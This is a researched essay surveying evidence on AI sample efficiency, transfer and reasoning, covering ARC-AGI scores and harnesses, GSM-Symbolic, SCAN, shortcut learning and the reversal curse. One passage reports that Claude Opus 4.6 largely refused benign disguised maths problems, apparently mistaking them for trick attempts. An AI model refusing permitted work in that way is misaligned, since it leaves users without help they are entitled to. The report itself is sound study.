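An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by filling in each enclosed space. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but combines several rules or steps. People take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests.

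Machines made little progress for years. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that performance stayed below 20% until 2024, while language models grew enormously. Larger training sets and networks were evidently not enough. The foundation adds that models answering without any reasoning or adaptation still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

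Two methods changed this. In test-time training, a program updates a network's parameters on the puzzle's examples before the network answers. This method reached 53.5% in the 2024 competition. The other method lets a language model reason at length before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 and o3 did from late 2024. Such a model can propose a rule, check it against each example and try another if it fails. In-context learning from a few examples therefore seems to need extended reasoning as well as a good starting point.

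ARC-AGI-2 was also hard for these systems, but only briefly. At its launch, ARC Prize (2025) reported 0% for pure language models and single digits for reasoning systems, while each puzzle had been solved by at least two people within two attempts. The top competition entry that year reached 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says the common element in that year's progress was a loop in which a system writes a solution, gets feedback and revises it. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. These scores meet the challenge as stated in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, unless the models had practised.

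### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar things such as keys, which had helped the players in Dubey and colleagues' experiment. Except for first levels, they also rejected any level that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

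The score depends on how many actions the player needs, counting those it spends on finding out how the game works. For level l of a five-level game,

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2, \qquad E = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{l=1}^{5} l\,S_l$$

where a_l is the number of actions the machine took and h_l is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed the level. An unfinished level scores zero, and a cap limits the credit for beating people. A machine that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%. If it takes ten times as many, it scores 1%. One that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40%, because later levels count for more.

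The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each one, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished it, so the 100% isn't a typical person's score. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

No leading model scored above 0.5% at launch. An entry in a preview competition the previous summer had done better on a few hidden games, with 12.58%. It was a small image network that learned by reinforcement which actions would change the screen, and it got through levels largely by trying things until something worked. The later scores rose very quickly:

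| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's memory features on | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The October and November scores may come from either set-up, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts both.

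### Two scores for one model

The two September figures for GPT-6 Astra differ because they come from different harnesses, the software that passes the screen to the model and the model's moves back to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses a long history so the model can keep using it.

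In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examined why the company's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

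With Astra, memory mattered even more than reasoning. The model scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Comparisons between models therefore have to use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

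ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare different companies' models, and says a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. But the higher figure is better for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A person who forgot their thoughts after each move would also learn a game slowly.

In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. The leading models tended either to misunderstand a game altogether or, once they understood it, to play it in about as few actions as people. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make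 next.

This is the most direct evidence so far against the claim that machine learning needs far more data than people do. Both learners were new to the game, and the machine needed less experience to reach the same result. The ability tested is also close to the one in Cotra's estimate, although people spend minutes on these games and she allowed an hour.

The comparison has limits. The testers earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing for saving moves, so they may have explored more than necessary. The rules don't count thinking, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and a machine can do a great deal of it between moves. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the testers cost about $13 for each game they tried, plus the bonus. Cost doesn't measure data use, but Byrnes's complaint about imagined practice would apply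 here too. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that equal efficiency doesn't show that people and models have formed the same concepts. The games are also simple worlds in which the same action in the same state always has the same effect, which is true of few jobs.

### Whether the models had practised

High scores would mean less if the models had trained on similar puzzles, and there is evidence that some had. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC. But in its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. The foundation concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. It believes that leading models in general have had extensive practice on such puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer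 can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, and can repeat this millions of times.

The foundation tried to prevent this with ARC-AGI-3. It published 25 games and held back another 110 that it had deliberately made unlike the public ones. This stops a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still build thousands of games in the same style to train on. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public and hasn't explained the model's gain. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 was level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, which it had beaten on ARC-AGI-3. The difference is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what Anthropic trained on.

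Some of the smaller models do well on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but badly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small from the company Thinking Machines scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, and in October a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Their ability to find the rule in a static puzzle evidently wasn't a general ability to learn. They may have had more training on the older format, or they may be bad at keeping track of a long game.

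If Astra did train on many similar games, its score would be weaker evidence that it can learn any kind of task quickly. It would still support Cotra's prediction, because by meta-learning she meant practising many short games until new ones are easy to learn. It is unclear how wide a family of tasks such practice would help with, and whether a developer would have to train models on each family separately.

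ARC scores may also depend on how well a system perceives the grids. People see shapes in a grid at once, while a language model usually receives rows of numbers. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu and colleagues (2025) treated the original puzzles as pictures, trained an ordinary image network on them from scratch, and considered its results competitive with those of leading language models. *ARC Prize 2025* also reports competitive results from networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining. On this view, ARC puzzles largely require visual priors, and a system that learns well can still score low because it perceives the grids poorly. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* extends the claim to ARC-AGI-3, arguing that perception matters more than planning there.

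The foundation disagrees about ARC-AGI-3. It cites a variant of one game in which Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% in a harness that Duke University researchers had built around other games. The screen format was the same in both cases, so the model could evidently read that screen. On another game it scored 0% with and without the harness, so the example doesn't rule out perception problems elsewhere. OpenAI's July experiment supports the same conclusion as the Duke result, because the score tripled even though the model still received every screen as text.

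### The cost of one more professional skill

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that models need far more teaching than people do to learn the skills of paid work. He points to job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, companies that supply AI developers with expert data. They recruit specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write market research. For each skill, hundreds of experts write example answers, explain their thinking and draw up marking schemes. An educated person, he says, doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. The industry already earns billions of dollars a year.

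The many attempts at each task have a partial explanation in information theory. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* observes that a model learns roughly one bit from each practice task when the only feedback is success or failure. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is one bit when p is a half, but only about 0.08 bits when the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts. A worked example from an expert contains far more, which is one reason to pay for it. Longer tasks make the problem worse, since a month-long project gives the model feedback only at the end of the month. A person on such a project learns along the way from many things, such as a colleague's frown or an error message, and thinks about why they happened.

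Published experiments suggest that a model can learn a skill from much less data than Patel describes, at least when it already has most of what it needs. In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) turned a pretrained model into a general assistant with 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small mathematical model on a single problem, and its score on a standard test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. The model attempted that problem many times, so the result is consistent with Patel's claim that models need many attempts, but it is evidence against his claim that they need many tasks.

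Neither experiment fully refutes the argument. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining and that the later examples mostly teach it a style of answering. The mathematical model had already trained on a great deal of mathematics. One problem can hardly have taught it the subject, so the extra training probably made it use what it knew more reliably. A trained model therefore needs little data to learn a new skill when that skill draws on abilities from pretraining, but these results can't show how much it needs otherwise.

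Spending on expert data shows how much companies find worth buying, which may be much more than a model needs to become competent. A firm that sells to lawyers wants a model that almost never makes a mistake in a filing, and the last few per cent of reliability may take most of the examples. Patel also compares the model with someone who is already educated, which is fair to a pretrained model, but he gives no measurement of how well either performs after a set number of examples. ARC-AGI-3 provides one for games. A similar test for office work would give a model and a newly hired professional the same unfamiliar procedure, the same manual and one week.

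The foundation's view is closer to Patel's than readers might expect from its scores. *ARC-AGI-3*, written before Astra, argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which the underlying model has enough knowledge and something can check the answers exactly. Collecting the knowledge and building the checks is expensive, so the foundation expects companies to automate one profitable field at a time. It says people can reason well even in fields they know little about. Astra's performance in games without instructions weakens this contrast between models and people, but games do provide an exact check, because the player either completes the level or doesn't.

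### Keeping what was learned

A model loses what it learns in context when the session ends, because its parameters haven't changed. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* says, "Everything that current models do, they do in their first hour on the job."

Making the session longer helps only up to a point. Standard attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A long record also contains a lot that is no longer relevant. The compaction in OpenAI's July experiment addresses both problems by replacing old material with a summary, but this risks losing a detail that later matters.

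Notes and programs can outlast a session if the system saves them. In a more elaborate harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built a set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added one for combat and another for moving patrols, and then wrote a fourth to check its predictions against the screen. Anyone could load these files into a later session, which would then start with a working model of the maze. This is a form of learning after deployment that requires no change to the network. It works better for knowledge that can be written down than for judgement or dexterity.

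Other work changes the model's parameters. Test-time training does this for a single puzzle, and NVIDIA's team won the 2025 ARC competition by combining it with synthetic puzzles in a 4-billion-parameter model. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), a model read a passage, wrote study notes about it and trained on the notes. Reinforcement learning rewarded notes that helped the model answer questions later without the passage. The model answered 47.0% of questions correctly after training on its own notes, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone.

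As that model was trained on more passages, however, it got worse at the earlier ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An update that reduces the error on new material also changes parameters that older knowledge depends on, and nothing in the training rule protects them. Pretraining avoids this by mixing its subjects, so that examples from every subject keep correcting the parameters, but a model learning on the job gets material in whatever order the work arrives.

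A company that solved this for one copy of a model would still have to decide what to do with thousands of copies in different jobs. One proposal is to train a copy in every occupation and combine what the copies learn into a single model. According to *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, this probably wouldn't work, because training as an accountant and training as a therapist would change the parameters in conflicting ways. The accountant copy would also have learned private information about its clients, which the company would have to remove before anyone else used the combined model.

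## Does what a model learns carry over to slightly different situations?

The transfer claim is about skills a model already has. Researchers use "transfer" for at least three abilities, and a system can have one without the others. The first is doing the same task with surface changes. A child who can work out the price of six apples at 40 pence can probably do it for seven pears at 35 pence. The second is combining familiar skills in a new way, as when a child who can add fractions and find the perimeter of a square works out the perimeter of a field with fractional sides. The third is carrying a skill from one field to another, as would happen if years of mathematics made the child better at chess or law.

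The claim that systems fail when the situation changes slightly is mainly about surface changes and new combinations. Predictions about how quickly AI will spread from one job to the next depend more on how well learning in one field carries over to another.

### Games, photographs and made-up commands

Lake and colleagues had only inferred, from the way the DQN worked, that new colours or a new goal would ruin its play. A year later, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, tested such changes in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. They trained A3C, a standard reinforcement learning program, on the normal game and tested it on altered versions. Moving the paddle slightly up the screen reduced A3C's score to almost nothing. Their own program learned rules about how objects affect one another and transferred much better.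 Like EMPA, it received a list of objects instead of raw pixels, but A3C still did badly when given the list.

A3C had practised on a single layout, so perhaps it only needed more variety. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. Agents that practised on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a smaller gap remained even at 16,000. In 2019 the same group released Procgen, a set of 16 such games in which agents needed to practise on 500 to 1,000 levels before they could cope with new ones at all. More variety helped, but agents needed far more of it than a person needs to get used to a platform game.

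In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on new photographs, which they collected by repeating the steps used to build the original ImageNet test set. The classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new photographs. Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2020 that much of this drop came from a bias in how the new photographs were chosen, which had made them harder than intended. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Few transfer tests include a human comparison, but Shankar and colleagues tested five trained people on both sets in 2020. The people were equally accurate on both, while every classifier was less accurate on the new set.

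The best-known test of whether networks can handle new combinations of familiar words is SCAN, from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). A network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When the test commands were a random sample of all the commands, the network got over 99% right. When networks were instead trained on "jump" only as a one-word command, along with every kind of command for other verbs, the best one got 1.2% of commands such as "jump twice" right.

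Lake and Baroni found a remedy in 2023, in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on a long series of small tasks, each of which gave the words new meanings. Its error rate on the "jump" test fell below 1%. In a similar test with invented words, 25 people gave the expected answer 81% of the time and the network 82%. The transformer learned to do this through practice at combining words, without a built-in grammar. It still failed completely when the correct output was longer than any it had practised.

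Zhou and colleagues reported in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that a pretrained OpenAI model correctly answered at least 99% of the SCAN commands that require longer outputs when given 14 examples of how to break a command into parts. With ordinary step-by-step examples, it got 16% right. SCAN had been public for four years by then, so the model's training data may have included it.

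### Why networks learn shortcuts

Training rewards any regularity that predicts the right answer, including one that holds only in the training data. In the usual version of CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the far right of the level. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the trained agent often ran past it to the right-hand end.

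Suppose an agent earns 1 for getting the coin, and the coin lies somewhere else in a fraction p of training levels. If an agent that simply runs right misses a coin of that kind with probability q, the two strategies differ in average reward by

$$\bar R_{\text{coin}} - \bar R_{\text{right}} = p\,q$$

In the usual game the coin is never placed at random, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the coin to the right-hand wall. Placing it at random in even a few levels gives the agent a reason. Langosco and colleagues found that doing so in 2% of the levels was enough to make the failure much rarer.

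Geirhos and colleagues gathered many such cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). For instance, a classifier may recognise cows by the grass behind them and then miss a cow on a beach. Schoolchildren do something similar when they learn to add whenever they see "altogether" in a maths problem.

More varied training data removes shortcuts by including cases where they fail. The effect can be large. Radford and colleagues reported in 2021 that CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images, matched an older classifier on ImageNet, with both scoring 76.2%. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP scored 60% and the older classifier 25%. On household objects photographed from odd angles, CLIP scored 72% and the older classifier 33%. Fang and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the possible causes and attributed most of CLIP's robustness to the variety of its training images.

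CLIP may have learned what a banana looks like in general, or its training data may have included so many sketches of bananas that sketches were no longer out of distribution. In the second case, it would still fail on kinds of images it wasn't trained on.

### New numbers in old problems

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) ran the most cited test of how language models handle surface changes to a problem, in *GSM-Symbolic*. They started from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions, turned each into a template, and generated 50 versions with different names and numbers. They also made harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and a set called GSM-NoOp in which the extra clause should make no difference to the answer. They tested 25 models, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of them.

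| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruct) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed that the models were copying steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. Of the changes in the table, new names and numbers come closest to a pure surface change, and the results for that change give this hypothesis little support. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and two of the five models did slightly better on the altered problems. Adding clauses that affect the answer makes a problem harder for anyone, so the lower scores on those problems don't by themselves show a failure of transfer.

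The smaller drops may be partly chance. A score of 87% on 100 questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{100}} \approx 3.4 \text{ percentage points}$$

The original analysis treated the score on those 100 questions as exact. Ivanova and colleagues objected to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post for the machine learning conference ICLR. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in their paper's appendix that the results aren't statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they defend their own assumptions.

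Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that treats versions of the same problem as related. Only eight models changed significantly. The altered problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this explained half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect disappeared under all four other prompt formats they tried. They left out OpenAI's models and the problems with added clauses, so their criticism doesn't apply to the most striking column of the table.

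### Five small kiwis

In one GSM-NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

An essay on LessWrong, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), disputes what such mistakes mean. Apple hadn't released the GSM-NoOp problems, so its author had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones and tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on them. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then checked the clause added to each problem and judged it truly irrelevant in only 117 of them. On those 117, accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. The essay concludes that the models had reasonably guessed that a teacher who mentions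 small kiwis means their size to affect the answer.

The essay presents this as news about the newest models, but GPT-4o, a 2024 model, also did well on the checked problems. If the check is sound, the original drop was largely due to faulty questions, even in 2024. However, the check may make the models look better than they are. A clause that misleads one language model may seem relevant to another, so filtering out doubtful clauses could also filter out real mistakes. The Apple paper reports at least one model mistake that is hard to excuse. When a question asked what Liam should pay now for some school supplies and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview took 10% off. Giving both sets of problems to schoolchildren would help settle the dispute, but neither study did so.

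Results for newer models depend on the test. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reports that every recent model it tested still lost some accuracy on GSM-Symbolic. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made thousands of new variants of the same 100 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98% on the originals. Its score on the variants, which gave larger changes more weight, stayed above 96% when Golsefid reworded the problems, added typing errors, changed the layout or inserted irrelevant sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash also lost little accuracy. The weaker GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68% with irrelevant sentences, so some models still have the old problem.

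All four models Golsefid tested did badly on problems with an impossible premise. The right response was to point out the impossibility, but o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini did so only 7% or 8% of the time. A much smaller Microsoft model did so 47% of the time. The instructions asked for a final number, which may have encouraged the models to give one. The models did better on problems that left out essential information, declining to answer over 90% of them.

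Children also calculate when they shouldn't. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble, France, told 97 primary-school pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Seventy-six pupils worked out an answer from the numbers of animals.

### Changed rules and scrambled text

Changing the names in a problem doesn't change how to solve it. A harder test changes a rule, so that a memorised method gives the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues did this for 11 tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), such as adding numbers in base 9 or giving the output of code in a version of Python that counts positions from one instead of zero. GPT-4 usually did better than chance but clearly worse than under the normal rules, although separate questions showed that it could generally follow the new rule.

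People can handle such changes better than models do. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) tested both on letter puzzles, such as "if 'abcd' becomes 'abce', what does 'ijkl' become?", using an alphabet in a scrambled order. People's scores stayed high, while those of OpenAI's models up to GPT-4 fell sharply. Webb and colleagues replied that GPT-4 could solve the altered puzzles when it could write and run code. They argued that it could recognize the analogy but had trouble counting along an unfamiliar alphabet.

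In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students. They disguised each problem in 13 ways without changing the mathematics, and nearly always told the model how to undo the disguise. In some versions they gave words their opposite meanings or mixed two problems together, and in others they wrote the text backwards or along a winding path through a grid.

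GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Claude Opus 4.6's dropped by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training makes it treat scrambled text as an attempt to trick it. Open models did much worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini, with two of them dropping by 47% and 53%. All the models handled redefined words fairly well, but had more trouble with disguises that separated the letters. When the text ran in alternate directions along the rows of a grid, Gemini still solved 99% of the 2024 problems, while an open model called Qwen3 solved 16%. When it ran up and down the columns, Gemini solved 65% and Qwen3 about 1%.

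This is partly due to tokenization, because scattering the letters replaces familiar tokens with rare short ones. A person reading letter by letter doesn't have this problem. The benchmark also counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of space before finishing. Golikov and colleagues call their disguises trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they report no test of people. Reading a long problem out of a grid would at least be tedious.

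Another of their experiments kept the problem the same but changed what came before it. Models had to solve several unrelated problems in a row, and only the last one counted. All the open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. In the models whose attention weights they measured, 10% to 16.5% of the weight in the middle and later layers still went to the earlier problems.

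### Facts learned in one direction

A person who learns that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* can usually say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. For *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues invented facts of this kind and trained GPT-3 on them. When the training sentences put a description before a name, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. GPT-4 showed the same pattern on facts about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but could name the celebrity from the parent in only 33%.

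The training rule explains why. Training on a sentence that goes from A to B raises p(B | A), the probability of B after A. By Bayes' theorem, the two directions are connected:

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)}$$

A consistent reasoner who raised p(B | A) without changing p(A) or p(B) would also have to raise p(A | B). Next-token prediction does not enforce this, and a training update for one direction can leave the other unchanged. A model can answer in both directions when the sentence is in its input, so the failure is in storing the fact.

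Golovneva and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on reversed copies of the text largely removes the problem. This is another case where broader data helps, because the training data then includes the fact in both directions. People also recall some things, such as the alphabet, more easily in one direction, but most people can reverse a simple fact without being taught it again.

### Orbits without a law of gravity

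A model might pass every test of surface changes and still not have learned why its predictions work. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility using simulated solar systems. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million of them until it could predict each planet's next position almost perfectly, even in systems it had never seen.

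Kepler could also predict orbits before anyone knew about gravity. He described a planet's path as an ellipse, and Newton later gave the force that produces it:

$$r = \frac{a(1-e^2)}{1+e\cos\vartheta} \qquad\qquad F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

In the first equation, r is the planet's distance from the sun, a and e fix the size and shape of the ellipse, and ϑ is the planet's position along it. In the second, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and G is a constant. Only the second equation helps with other problems, such as the path of a falling apple.

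Vafa and colleagues tested which one the transformer was closer to by training it further on a small sample of forces and having it predict the rest. The predictions were poor. The formulas that best fit these predictions were nonsensical, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and each of five samples of solar systems gave a different formula. A simple method given the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time.

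Vafa and colleagues included two force readings from every test orbit in the training data, because an orbit alone doesn't reveal a planet's mass. A heavy planet and a light one follow the same path around a much heavier sun. With the readings, the model only had to work out how the force changes along the orbit. The model also failed in a version with two bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the motion.

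They found something similar in the board game Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a model that keeps track of the board should treat such sequences alike. They assigned a random label to each position, trained the model on a few examples, and measured

$$P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \;\big|\; \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

where x and x′ are sequences of moves, φ gives the position they lead to, and m̂ is the model's predicted label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, a transformer that had learned from millions of games scored 0.70. An untrained one scored 0.71. When another model had to draw the board, it often got pieces wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. It had learned as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move.

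Both results are examples of shortcut learning. A model given much of a planet's past path can extend the ellipse without working out a force, and its training didn't require it to find one. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the model didn't learn gravity, and connects the world model a transformer learns to its inductive biases, the assumptions that favour some solutions over others. Vafa and colleagues show that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law. However, their transformer was trained only on orbits, while large language models are also trained on Newton's writings.

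People can also fail to carry over what they know about everyday physics from one task to another. In 1980, McCloskey and colleagues asked American university students, most of whom could presumably catch a ball, to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube. Many drew a path that kept curving, although the ball would go straight.

### From mathematics to other fields

Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. How quickly AI improves at other tasks depends partly on how well the gains from this training carry over.

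In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues tested whether learning carries over when a task changes slightly. They trained the same model in two ways, by imitating correct answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) and by reinforcement learning (RL). One task was a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was navigating a city, with compass directions in training and "left" and "right" in the test.

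| Test with changed rules | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| City navigation, each step | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Training by imitation made the model worse at the altered task than it was before training, while reinforcement learning made it better. But the improvement in the card game was small, and in both tests the altered task was nearly the same as the original.

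In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 open models that developers had trained to reason. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics had not improved much in other fields. Transfer again depended on the type of training. When the researchers trained one model on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning improved its performance in other fields, while imitation often damaged abilities it already had.

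How far the gains spread may depend on what the model learned in pretraining. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared reinforcement learning in six fields. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when this training was in a different field, but to improve at logic puzzles, simulation or reading tables they needed training in that field. Cheng and colleagues point out that the first three fields are common in pretraining data and the other three are not. Reinforcement learning in one field therefore seems to help a model use what it already knows about another, which is a weaker form of transfer than applying a skill in a field it knows little about.

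People aren't very good at transferring what they learn either. In a 1980 experiment, Gick and Holyoak asked people how a doctor could use rays to destroy a tumour without also destroying healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About one person in ten thinks of this unaided. Only about three in ten found it after reading a story about a general who splits up his army to attack a fortress by several roads, but about three-quarters did when they were also given a hint that the story might help. Many had the idea they needed but didn't notice that it applied. In 2017, Sala and Gobet reviewed studies of chess, music and memory training and found little sign that any of them improves unrelated skills.

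David Hugh-Jones uses this human weakness to predict slow progress in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), a post on the blog Wyclif's Dust. He argues that people spend years specialising partly because much of a job is tacit knowledge that nobody writes down. He sees no reason why the tacit skills of a good lawyer should help an AI to be a good doctor, and expects AI to master one field after another in "a slow grind". He offers no data on how well models transfer tacit skills, and he accepts that neural networks seem able to do anything people can. His argument is quite different from the claim that models transfer learning poorly, because an AI could transfer skills as well as a person does and still need separate training for every profession.

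## Can machine learning systems reason about cause and effect?

The reasoning claim covers both logic and causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl is the best-known defender of the part about causes. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he wrote that machine learning relied almost entirely on statistical associations, and that a system limited to these could not be the basis for human-level intelligence.

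### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels. Answering a question takes information from its own level or a higher one.

| Level | Example | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | What does a symptom tell a doctor about a disease? | $P(y \mid x)$ |
| Intervention (doing) | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | $P(y \mid do(x))$ |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | $P(y_x \mid x', y')$ |

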